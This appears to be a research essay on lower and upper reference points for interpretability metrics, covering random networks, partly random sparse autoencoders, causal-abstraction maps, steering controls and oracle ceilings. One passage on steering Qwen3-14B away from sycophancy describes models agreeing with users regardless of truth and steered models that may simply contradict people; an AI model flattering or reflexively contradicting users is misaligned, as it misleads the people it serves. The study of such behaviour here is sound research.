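One reading of these results is that a metric that can't distinguish a trained network from a random one measures nothing that the network learned. The first version of the paper suggested that SAEs themselves provide limited insight into learned computation. The current version makes the more cautious claim that high average scores are insufficient evidence of learned features, and adds that SAEs on trained models may well capture more than SAEs on random ones.

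Defenders of SAEs can reply that the latents in a random network are real. The "record" latent does fire on "record", so its description deserves a high score. But treating that score as evidence that the model learned something repeats the mistake made with the sentiment probes on randomised BERT. When Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model, the interpretability scores were similarly close, at 0.87 and 0.90.

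An average fuzzing score can support a claim about training only if it clearly exceeds the score on a random network. But a tie in the average doesn't show that the SAE latents represent the same things in both networks, and the entropy results show that they don't.

A random network can score higher than the trained one, in which case it is not a lower bound. This happened in 2023 with a one-layer transformer. Researchers made a random version by shuffling the entries within each trained weight matrix, then trained an SAE on each network. Under automated interpretation, the random network's latents had the higher median score because more of them responded to a single token. Among the remaining latents, the trained network's scored higher.

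Human raters in that experiment scored the trained model higher, but their ratings depended both on what a latent responded to and on whether it made sensible next words more likely. A network with shuffled weights has no sensible effect on its output. The same applies to a test in which a language model used the descriptions to predict a latent's effect on the next token. Median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained model and 0.5, the chance level, for the random one.

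### Board games, where the control worked

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) found a much larger difference between trained and random networks. They used two existing small language models, one trained on transcripts of chess games and one on transcripts of Othello games. The transcripts list moves and never show the board, but the models keep track of where the pieces are. This gives an SAE a known set of properties to find, such as "there is a knight on f3".

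Each SAE gets two scores, coverage and reconstruction. Coverage is the F1 score of the latent that best detects each property, averaged over all properties. Reconstruction measures how well the board in 1,000 games can be worked out from latents that were at least 95% precise for some property in 1,000 other games. The linear probes in the last row were trained on labelled boards, so they show how much information was available.

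| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The difference probably arises because no single token contains the answer. A latent that detects the latest move is easy to describe but gives little information about the other squares, since the position depends on the whole game so far. A random network passes the moves along without computing the position.

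Coverage has a higher floor than reconstruction, partly because each property is scored using the best of thousands of latents. The floor is also higher for Othello than for chess. At most 32 of the 768 chess properties can be true at once, compared with up to 64 of the 128 Othello properties, so a latent that fires indiscriminately will be right more often in Othello.

These results may not fully apply to language models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that an Othello model uses far more features at once than language models do, and more as the board fills up. Still, the example suggests that an untrained network is a sensible lower reference point in a testbed when the planted answer has to be computed from several parts of the input, but not when a single token reveals it.

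### Causal tests that a random network can pass

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this problem can also affect experiments that change a model's activations, even though they test what the network does with the information. The paper studies causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

The IOI circuit's task is to complete the sentence about Mary and John with the right name. One possible algorithm records whether the first or the second name is repeated, then outputs the other name. To test for this algorithm, a researcher trains an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold that record. The researcher then copies those coordinates from one sentence's activation into another's, reverses the map and runs the rest of the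 network. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

Most researchers restrict the map to a linear one, such as a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
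2. No two inputs give the same activations at any layer.
3. Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

A map with unlimited flexibility can identify the input from the activation because of the second condition. It can then select an activation that makes the rest of the network produce whatever the algorithm requires, and the third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

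The proof does not cover untrained networks because of the fifth condition, but the experiments include them. A small random network reached over 80% on a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, using the most complex map tested. On the name task, a map with eight layers gave nearly perfect scores for random Pythia models on examples it had not been trained on. The map also worked for a 31-million-parameter Pythia model that never learns the task. With linear maps, Pythia-410M came close to a perfect score only once it was fully trained, and the score rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy.

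An untrained network is an informative baseline because its score shows how much of a trained network's score comes from the map. If the untrained network already scores near 100%, no trained network can beat it by enough to matter. Untrained networks score lower with a linear map, which makes the linear map a more useful test, but this doesn't prove that networks store information linearly. A network could use a variable stored in a form that only a more flexible map can find.

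### How the choice of random weights moves the floor

Keeping the trained embeddings usually gives the random network more usable information. Keeping them is appropriate if the claim is about what the later layers add, as with the geography probes that could already recover much of a place's location from its embedding. If the claim is about training as a whole, the embeddings should be random too.

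The size of the weights also matters. Heap and colleagues found that the re-randomised networks, whose weights matched the trained ones in mean and variance, resembled the trained model more closely than step 0 did. The difference was clearest in the total strength with which latents fired in the larger models. They suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights. An author who used only step 0 as a control could therefore report a larger gap that was partly due to weight size.

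However, matching the scale of the weights does not guarantee that the activations will have the same scale. Among the example latents printed for layer 12 of Pythia-6.9B, the strongest activation was 8 in the trained model, 13 at step 0 and 46 in the re-randomised model with trained embeddings. These are single latents, but the differences are a reason to check the scale of the activations as well as the weights.

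A single random network gives little information about how much the floor varies. Heap and colleagues used five random seeds for the smallest model only. In a randomisation test, the lowest possible p-value is 0.5 with one random network and about 0.17 with five. Reaching 0.05 takes 19. Each variant took about one hour on an A100 for Pythia-70M and 70 hours for Pythia-6.9B, so 19 random networks would take about 19 hours at the smallest size and 1,330 at the largest. A reasonable compromise is to measure the variation on a small model and run only a few random networks at full size.

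### The same model without the plant

In a planted testbed, the claim is usually that the method found the particular structure the builders planted, which is narrower than the claim that training produced what it found. An untrained network is a weak test of the narrower claim because it lacks both the planted structure and everything else that training produces.

A model trained in the same way but without the plant is a closer control than an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues used an early version of this control in their second test. They shuffled the labels of the training images, trained the same architecture until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its saliency maps with those of a normally trained model. The new model had been trained, but there was no real relation between images and labels for it to learn. Its gradient maps were substantially different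 from the normal model's. However, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and someone looking at the integrated-gradients maps could have mistaken them for genuine explanations.

One possible control for Pando, whose models are copies of Gemma-2-2B with a planted decision rule, is the original Gemma. It has no planted rule, but it also lacks the side effects of finetuning. A copy finetuned on shuffled answers would have more of those effects, but it would have to memorise the answers, which may leave other traces. The best control is probably a copy finetuned on a different rule, because it has learned the same kind of task in the same way.

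Pando already contains many such copies, so this control needs no further training. A researcher could take the fields that a tool ranks highest in one model and grade them against the rule planted in another model with the same ten fields. If both rules use three fields chosen at random, a perfect tool would pick an average of 3 × 3/10 = 0.9 fields from the other rule, for an F1 of 0.30, compared with 1 on the correct rule. A tool that always favours brands and colours would score about the same on both.

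On Pando, the logit lens's scores depended far more on which field it was scoring than on whether the field was part of the rule. Random weights would probably remove this bias toward certain fields along with the rule, so the scores could differ clearly from those on an untrained Gemma without containing anything useful about the rule. Grading the scores against another model's rule would expose the problem.

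A control is harder to build for circuits, because a network trained on the same task without the planted circuit may learn that circuit anyway. A model with a different planted circuit would be a safer control. For artificial activations, a builder could regenerate the data without one feature and check how well the SAE appears to recover that feature.

### Results that would settle the question

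Builders can test whether an untrained network is a good enough control for their testbed by running several methods, including a deliberately broken one, on the planted model, an untrained network and a trained model with a different plant. If each method's score on the planted model exceeds its scores on both controls by about the same amount, the untrained network is sufficient. If the broken method scores higher on the planted model than on the untrained network, but no higher than on the model with a different plant, the untrained network is too low a reference point, and the testbed should require the other control.

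For SAEs on ordinary language models, the decisive test compares latents with similar token entropy in trained and random networks. If the two still score the same on latents that respond to many different tokens, with enough seeds to detect a modest difference, then automated interpretation measures little or nothing that the model learned. If the trained model scores higher, then latents that respond to single tokens caused the tie in the average scores. The one-layer transformer and the plots for Pythia-6.9B both suggest that the trained model would score higher, but neither result includes the repeated random networks needed to confirm this.

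## How random a random dictionary has to be

A random dictionary is a useful floor only if the random part of the SAE is the part that affects the score. Researchers disagree about how much of the SAE to randomise. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs came close to fully trained ones on standard metrics, whereas the fully random SAE in Chanin's audit scored below the trained one on all six metrics. The results differ mainly because the partly random SAEs could learn much more than the fully random one.

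### Feature recovery on artificial data

Korznikov and colleagues use artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and count a feature as recovered if its highest cosine similarity is above 0.8. In one setting, all features are equally frequent. In the other, which is closer to real models, the most frequent features appear in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000.

They tested four SAE designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch. JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The table gives the share of features that each design recovered.

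| Design | Equal frequencies | Varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7 to 9% |

With varied frequencies, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the rarer features. In the paper's February abstract, Korznikov and colleagues presented the 9% as a result about SAEs in general and concluded that SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the current abstract, they limit the finding to three of the four designs and conclude that existing metrics are insufficient to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because TopK recovered nearly everything in the simpler setting. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's simpler firing rule may be more stable, but they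 doubt that the advantage carries over to real models.

They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, at two sparsity levels each. The average best cosine ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, where random directions would score about 0.15 at most, and the explained variance ranged from 77% to 95%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding most of the features. But ranking the eight SAEs by explained variance gives the same order as ranking them by feature recovery, except that one neighbouring pair is swapped.

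### Scores of the three partly random baselines

A real language model has no known features to count, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with the three baselines in their checklist. In the frozen decoder baseline, the decoder's directions stay fixed at random values. In the frozen encoder baseline, the encoder's weights do. In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, the decoder's directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

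The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The scores are means and standard deviations over three seeds, except the automated interpretation score, which comes from a single run on 200 latents.

| | Explained variance | Automated interpretation | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
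| Fully trained | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 ± 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 ± 0.004 | no mean printed | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 ± 0.004 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

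The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). It uses the best baseline for each metric, which was the soft-frozen decoder for interpretability and editing and the frozen decoder for probing. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.126 lower when the probe could use five latents, and the frozen decoder scored 0.166 lower on editing.

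The soft-frozen decoder matters even more in the other settings. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, it was the best baseline at single-latent probing as well, for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Without it, the claim of a match would rest mostly on single-latent probing at layer 12.

That comparison is also too noisy to establish a match. With three seeds and standard deviations of this size, the gap between two SAEs would have to be about 0.05 to stand out, and the observed gap is 0.03. Probing with five latents is less noisy. When Chanin scored one SAE repeatedly with different seeds, single-latent scores varied about three times as much as five-latent scores.

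### Ties that say little about random directions

RAVEL averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, so the reference point for RAVEL scores is 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is only slightly better than making no edit. The damaged SAEs in Chanin's audit scored below both, at 0.29, presumably because their edits also changed facts that should have stayed the same.

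At layer 19, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512, and its baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509. On Llama-3-8B, the trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.527, while a baseline that explained none of the variance scored 0.485. Editing barely worked even with a trained SAE, so these similar scores can't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the baselines' success at sparse probing to the size of the dictionary, since some of its many thousands of latents will correlate with any concept by chance. This is plausible for sparse probing, which selects the best latents. It doesn't explain the soft-frozen decoder's score of 0.88 on automated interpretation, because the 200 latents scored were a random sample of those that fire at all. Automated interpretation depends only on when a latent fires, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder could still learn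 that.

With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. The paper shows some readable latents from that baseline, such as one that fires on names of sports teams, but its examples come from the top-scoring latents.

### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the random start, but it allows a turn of 37 degrees. At the limit, the decoder direction d is

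d = 0.8s + 0.6u,

where s is the random start and u is any direction perpendicular to it. The length of d is still 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose u freely. If a feature has cosine c with the start, the best choice of u is the part of the feature perpendicular to s, rescaled to length 1. The cosine between d and the feature is then

0.8c + 0.6√(1 − c²).

If a latent's starting direction is perpendicular to the feature, c is 0 and the result is 0.6. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all random starting directions are almost perpendicular to any given feature, so almost any latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature.

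Even the best random starting direction does only slightly better. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 1/48, or about 0.021. The best of 73,728 starting directions is about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, at a cosine of 0.09. Training can raise this to 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.996, or about 0.67, so almost all of the alignment comes from learning.

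Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder is unlikely to align with real features beyond what its random start provides. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given feature lies within reach of any latent. The calculation is sound, but it only covers exact matches. A cosine of 0.67 is an inexact match, but it is still 32 standard deviations above the average for a random direction. The 35 trained SAEs in Chanin's audit had average cosines of 0.56 to 0.79 with the planted features they were matched to, although in a smaller space.

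Several latents can also combine to represent one feature. Suppose k latents each have a cosine of 0.6 with it and the rest of their directions are unrelated to one another. The cosine between their sum and the feature is

1 / √(1 + 1.78/k).

This is 0.83 for four latents and 0.92 for ten. If the encoder activates such a group together, the SAE can reconstruct the feature almost exactly, even though none of its individual directions is close to the feature's.

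The constraint is even weaker in small testbeds. In the 100-dimensional data, a latent can reach the recovery threshold of 0.8 if its starting direction has a cosine of at least 0.28 with the feature. On average, about seven of 3,200 random starts are that close to a given feature. A soft-frozen decoder could therefore, in principle, recover nearly every planted feature, while a truly random dictionary would recover none. BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered less than 10% on the same test.

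A stricter limit would help, but it would have to be very strict. In Gemma-2-2B, the best random start has a cosine of 0.09 with a feature. Requiring a direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its start still lets it reach 0.40 with a feature, and requiring at least 0.99 lets it reach 0.23.

### Where the limit of 0.8 came from

Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. A tenth of the way through training, it explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. At that point, its decoder directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their random starting directions. The researchers wanted to test whether SAEs get most of their scores from small adjustments to those starting directions, a pattern known as lazy training.

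The soft-frozen decoder suits that purpose. Its JumpReLU version explained 79% of the variance, so it resembles an SAE early in training more than a random dictionary. Its high scores suggest that later changes to the decoder directions add little on some metrics. The SAE may still have learned something, because most of the useful alignment can develop within the limit on how far those directions can move.

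A summary on the model-sharing site Hugging Face describes the paper's three baselines as SAEs with random components that are "never trained". That is true of the frozen encoder's weights and the frozen decoder's directions, but not of the soft-frozen decoder.

### Why the fully random SAE scored lower

In an SAE with 73,728 latents and 2,304 dimensions, the encoder and decoder each have about 170 million weights. Training adjusts both sets of weights in the soft-frozen baseline, only the encoder weights in the frozen-decoder baseline, and only the decoder weights in the frozen-encoder baseline. The random SAE that Chanin used on Gemma-2-2B had only one tuned value, a threshold shared by all latents and set to match the trained SAE's sparsity.

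The two papers report similar results when they randomise the same part. Sparse probing depends only on the encoder, so the frozen encoder is the fair comparison for Chanin's random SAE. With five latents, the frozen encoder scored 0.731 against 0.849 for the trained SAE, and Chanin's random SAE scored 0.744 against 0.858. Guessing scores 0.5, so the frozen encoder achieved 66% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing, and Chanin's random SAE achieved 68%. The match is closer than one should expect, since the papers used different SAEs and different sets of tasks.

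RAVEL uses both the SAE's encoder and its decoder, so learning either one helps. The SAE with a frozen encoder scored 0.641 and the one with a frozen decoder scored 0.554, while Chanin's SAE, in which both were random, scored 0.291.

The SAE with the frozen decoder still had a trained encoder, so its good probing score shows that an encoder can learn useful firing patterns even when the decoder's directions are random. To test whether those patterns need to be learned at all, an experimenter has to randomise the encoder.

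### Uniform and covariance-matched directions

A frozen direction can still contain information about the language model, depending on how the experimenter draws it. Real activations vary much more along some axes than others. Korznikov and colleagues tried drawing directions uniformly at random and drawing them to match the covariance of real activations. Directions drawn the second way point more often along the axes with the most variation.

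In the table, covariance matching raised the frozen decoder's explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570 and its five-latent probing score from 0.768 to 0.797, but hardly changed its RAVEL score. For the frozen encoder, covariance matching lowered explained variance from 0.475 to 0.112 and RAVEL from 0.641 to 0.400, possibly because many of the latents then respond to the same few axes and fire on the same texts.

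The paper's main results use the better-performing version of each baseline, which is a sensible way to make the comparison demanding. As a floor, however, a covariance-matched decoder provides a narrower test, because its directions already reflect which axes matter most in the language model. An SAE that beats it has learned more than those axes, but one that only ties with it may still have learned them.

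### Random directions in steering experiments

Steering raises the same problem for single directions. In steering, experimenters add a multiple of a direction to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. They often find the direction by averaging the differences in activations between paired texts, one with the behaviour and one without. To show that the direction is specific to the behaviour, they compare it with random directions, usually of the same length.

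Five random directions may be enough for a stable average. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares each steering direction with five random ones of the same length. For one answer format, the average standardised effect ranged from 4.84 to 5.06, depending on which random direction served as the baseline. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are all nearly perpendicular to the steering direction, so the five comparisons are much the same. None of them tests how the steering direction compares with directions that partly resemble it.

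Equal length doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, because a model may be far more sensitive in some directions than in others. A random direction could lose simply because it changes very little of anything. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead match directions by KL divergence, which measures how far steering shifts the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts. For a small push of size c along direction v, it is approximately

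½ c² vᵀFv,

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. They adjust c until every direction causes about the same shift.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used both kinds of matching on four models and seven behaviours, along with directions rebuilt from shuffled labels. The real directions changed the intended behaviour substantially more than any of the three controls did. This is good evidence that steering does more than disturb the model, but a control's average effect can be small even when some individual draws have large effects.

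Luo and colleagues steered the model Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, and compared the real direction with 320 random directions of each of three kinds. The real direction had an effect of 4.23.

| Random directions | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that beat the real direction | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more |
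|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Random within the eight main axes of the activations | 3.84 | 0 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Rebuilt with shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The shuffled-label directions often closely resemble the real one. To make them, the experimenter randomly swaps the two texts in some pairs, which reverses the sign of those differences, and then averages as before. If every pair had exactly the same difference, any set of swaps would give a multiple of it, and rescaling would restore the original direction or its exact opposite. Real pairs differ from one another but still share part of their direction. The standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

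A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the real steering direction with length 1, and rms is the root mean square. For this model and layer, A is 0.61, close to the measured 0.577. Using more pairs doesn't reduce it, because averaging shrinks the shared part and the rest at the same rate.

All four shuffled directions that beat the real one had cosines above 0.8 with it. About half of such directions point the opposite way, so their effects tend to cancel in an average. A probe trained on shuffled labels doesn't have a similar problem, because it performs at chance on new examples.

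### How much of the effect a partly aligned direction keeps

Luo and colleagues also grouped all 960 random directions by their cosine with the real one. Directions with a cosine near 0 had 29% of the real direction's effect. The share rose to 73% at a cosine of 0.30, 85% at 0.49 and 91% at 0.69. At the same amount of disturbance, a direction with a cosine of about 0.67 would have roughly 90% of the real direction's effect.

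This may help explain why the soft-frozen decoder matched trained SAEs on RAVEL, since its directions can reach that level of alignment. The evidence is indirect. It comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model, the three kinds of random direction differ in more than their cosines, and RAVEL involves editing facts, not steering a behaviour.

A random direction can also have a substantial effect. The uniformly random directions had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the real direction's, so zero would have been too low a baseline.

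A steering direction can beat random ones and still fail to do what was intended. In a follow-up on 64 facts, the steered models gave the correct answer better scores when the user was wrong. But in three of four tests they gave it worse scores when the user was right, so steering may simply have made them contradict people. Luo and colleagues found this by reversing the user's opinion, and a comparison with random directions could not have shown it.

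### Random latents in a volatility model

Random controls can also come from the trained SAE itself. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model*, from an ICML 2026 workshop, studies a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings suggested by option prices. The network was trained on 45 days of trading in options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The researchers could calculate the relevant financial quantities directly, so they had known values to compare with the SAE's latents.

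The usual checks found five families of concepts that were stable across random seeds. One was moneyness, which describes how an option's agreed price compares with the current price of the fund. Probes on the latents also recovered four other quantities from new data, with an R² between 0.27 and 0.49.

The next test was patching, which changes a latent's value and measures how far the forecast moves. As a control, the study patched random latents from the same SAE. Latents for moneyness had 4.49 times the effect of the random ones (p < 0.001). For the other four families, the average effect was no larger than that of random latents. The paper concludes that the concepts an SAE encodes are distinct from those the network uses.

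If latents do no better than random ones from the same SAE, the control shows only that they are not unusually influential; the network may still use the concept. The concept could also be spread over several latents, and then patching them one at a time would understate its effect. The testbed can't show which of these explanations is right, because we know the quantities themselves but not how the network uses them.

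The study also patched a pair of latents, one for moneyness and one for the previous slope of volatility across option prices. Compared with 300 random pairs, this pair had p = 0.030, meaning that about eight random pairs did at least as well. The result would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for even two tests.

### Which control tests which claim

The right amount of randomness depends on which part of the SAE, or which property of a direction, the claim is about.

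| Control | What it learns or retains | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random SAE with matched sparsity | One threshold | Training the SAE improved the score |
| Frozen encoder | Thresholds and decoder | Learned firing patterns matter |
| Frozen decoder, uniform directions | Encoder | Learned directions matter, if the metric uses the decoder |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched directions | Encoder, and the main axes of the activations | Learned directions matter beyond those axes |
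| Soft-frozen decoder | Encoder, and a large part of each direction | The metric rewards precise directions over roughly aligned ones |
| Uniformly random steering directions, matched on KL divergence | No information about the behaviour | A steering direction does more than an arbitrary disturbance of equal size |
| Steering directions from shuffled labels | Often much of the real direction | The correct labels produce a stronger effect than random swaps do |
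| Random latents from the same SAE | Everything the SAE learned | A latent affects the model more than other latents do |

The soft-frozen decoder can learn a large part of the structure that a floor should be unable to recover, so it is not a floor. But if it does as well as a new SAE on a metric, that metric can't support a claim that the SAE has more accurate directions. Testing whether the SAE learned any useful directions at all requires a decoder that stays random and a metric that depends on the decoder.

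## What the upper reference point should be

An upper bound shows how good a score is. A score of 0.80 is good if the best possible answer scores 0.85, but mediocre if it scores 1. Researchers can also use the upper bound to test the metric, by submitting the answer they planted as if it were another method's output. A sound metric should rank that answer first.

### Submitting the right answer to the metric

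Chanin tested SAE metrics on artificial activations by scoring a perfect oracle, which uses the true features. The test exposed a serious fault in SCR, a metric that checks whether deleting the latents for an unwanted attribute removes a probe's bias. At SCR's standard setting, which deletes ten latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the oracle. A team could therefore have improved its SAE and dropped in a ranking based on SCR.

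The trained SAEs alone did not reveal this, because among them SCR had a rank correlation of 0.65 with true decoder quality. The oracle's limited size doesn't explain its low rank, since every SCR task used features it contained. The oracle may rank low because it stores the unwanted attribute in one or two latents, so most of the ten deletions remove something else. An SAE that spreads the attribute over ten latents would lose less other information. With only 9 to 12 tasks per random seed, some of the 11 SAEs may also have scored well by luck. But the correlation with true quality fell to −0.64 when SCR deleted 500 latents, and on Gemma-2-2B the standard SCR score declined during training for two of four SAEs.

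When sparse probing could use 16 latents to detect a single feature, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Those SAEs were nearly tied, and even a perfect SAE would lead them by less than 0.01. For comparison, when Chanin rescored one Gemma-2-2B SAE with different seeds, two five-latent probing scores had to differ by 0.012 for the difference to be reliable.

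A harder test can fix this. The 16-latent score's correlation with true quality rose from 0.49 on single features to 0.87 on tasks that combined two or three features, such as whether two features are both firing. Harder tasks can't fix SCR, because they don't help when a metric scores a wrong answer above the correct one.

### Four kinds of ceiling

Builders can choose among several ceilings, which differ in how much of the answer they supply.

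| Ceiling | What the builders supply | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Full oracle | The true features and their strengths on every input | A perfect method could work out both |
| True dictionary with a fitted encoder | The true directions, but not the strengths | Methods have to compute the strengths with the same kind of encoder |
| Supervised method | Labels for the properties of interest | The labels describe the right properties, and the method uses them well |
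| Agreement between repeat measurements | A second measurement of the same thing | The errors in the two measurements are independent |

### An oracle with fewer latents than features

The oracle in Chanin's audit had 4,096 latents, like the trained SAEs, so it covered only a quarter of the 16,384 features. It still scored 1 for decoder quality because that score averages over the 4,096 matched pairs and leaves out the unmatched features. If each unmatched feature counted as zero, the oracle would score 0.25, and no SAE of that size could score much higher by representing features one at a time.

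Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend this mismatch because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the models have features. However, training rewards accurate reconstruction, and an SAE with too few latents can often reconstruct better by mixing several features in one latent.

The same thing happens if an SAE is allowed too few latents per input. Suppose two perpendicular features each have strength 1, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. The oracle has no error when one feature appears alone, but its squared error is 1 when both appear. A latent that points halfway between the two features has a squared error of 0 when both appear and 1/2 when only one does. If both features appear in a fraction q of inputs and only one appears in the rest, the average error is q for the oracle and (1 − q)/2 for the mixed latent. The mixed latent therefore has a lower average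 error than the oracle whenever q is above one third.

An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), found this effect in a small artificial dataset. When the SAEs could use fewer latents than there were active features, a trained SAE reconstructed the data better than one built from the correct features, so choosing between them by reconstruction would have selected the wrong one. An oracle is therefore an upper bound for feature recovery but not necessarily for reconstruction.

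### The true dictionary with a fitted encoder

A full oracle also does not have to work out which features are active. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an ordinary SAE encoder cannot always do this, even where a slower procedure could. Their proof covers data with more features than dimensions and at least two features active at once.

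A small case shows why. Take three directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and let at most two be active at a time, with positive strengths. Every point then has exactly one correct set of strengths, which one can find by checking which two directions the point lies between. An ordinary SAE instead computes the strength of latent 3 in one pass, as

max(0, w · x + b),

where w is a fixed list of weights. To give the right strength whenever d₃ appears with d₁, the encoder has to ignore d₁, so w · d₁ must be 0. Inputs that combine d₃ with d₂ require w · d₂ = 0 as well. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both d₁ and d₂, and with w = 0 the latent can't respond to d₃ either.

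O'Neill and colleagues measured the size of the loss on data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. They fixed the decoder at the true directions and trained only the encoder. An encoder with an extra hidden layer recovered the true strengths nearly 10% better than the ordinary one, by average correlation. The best results came from starting with the ordinary encoder's answer and optimising the strengths separately for each input.

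This ceiling helps locate a method's errors. The gap between the full oracle and the fitted encoder is the error from computing strengths in one pass, while the gap between the fitted encoder and a trained SAE comes mostly from the SAE not having found the right directions. But the fitted encoder is only an estimate of what is achievable. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the loss disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough. A badly trained reference encoder sets the ceiling too low, which makes the method being tested look better than it is.

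A more flexible encoder does not always help when the SAE also has to learn the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one by one and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. These had the best reconstructions of the five designs tested but recovered features poorly. When the same features had to share fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved and recovery got worse. The encoder was apparently using accidental overlaps between features to make up for wrong directions in the dictionary, which can't happen when the dictionary is fixed at the true directions.

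### Supervised methods as ceilings

On an ordinary language model nobody has the true dictionary, but researchers may have labels. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a reference dictionary from labels for GPT-2 small on the IOI task of completing a sentence with the right name. They labelled each sentence with the name to be predicted, the repeated name and the order of the two. The feature for a label value v is

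u(v) = average activation over sentences with value v − average activation over all sentences.

To change a name from Mary to Anna in an activation, they subtracted u(Mary) and added u(Anna). More than 80% of the time, this led to the same prediction as copying in the model's real activation from a sentence about Anna. They then placed SAEs on a scale where 0 means no edit and 1 means the supervised edit. SAEs trained on sentences from this task gave some control but required changing more features. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more changes to have a clear effect.

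The scale is useful only if its two ends are far apart. For the repeated name, making no edit already agreed with the target most of the time, and the SAEs' results often fell within the margin of error between 0 and 1. The choice of labels also matters because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, an SAE could be useful and still do badly if it divides the task into different concepts. They reduced this risk by letting each edit use whichever SAE features worked best, regardless of meaning. On their interpretability test, however, the supervised dictionary was guaranteed a perfect score because each of its features was defined to stand for one label value.

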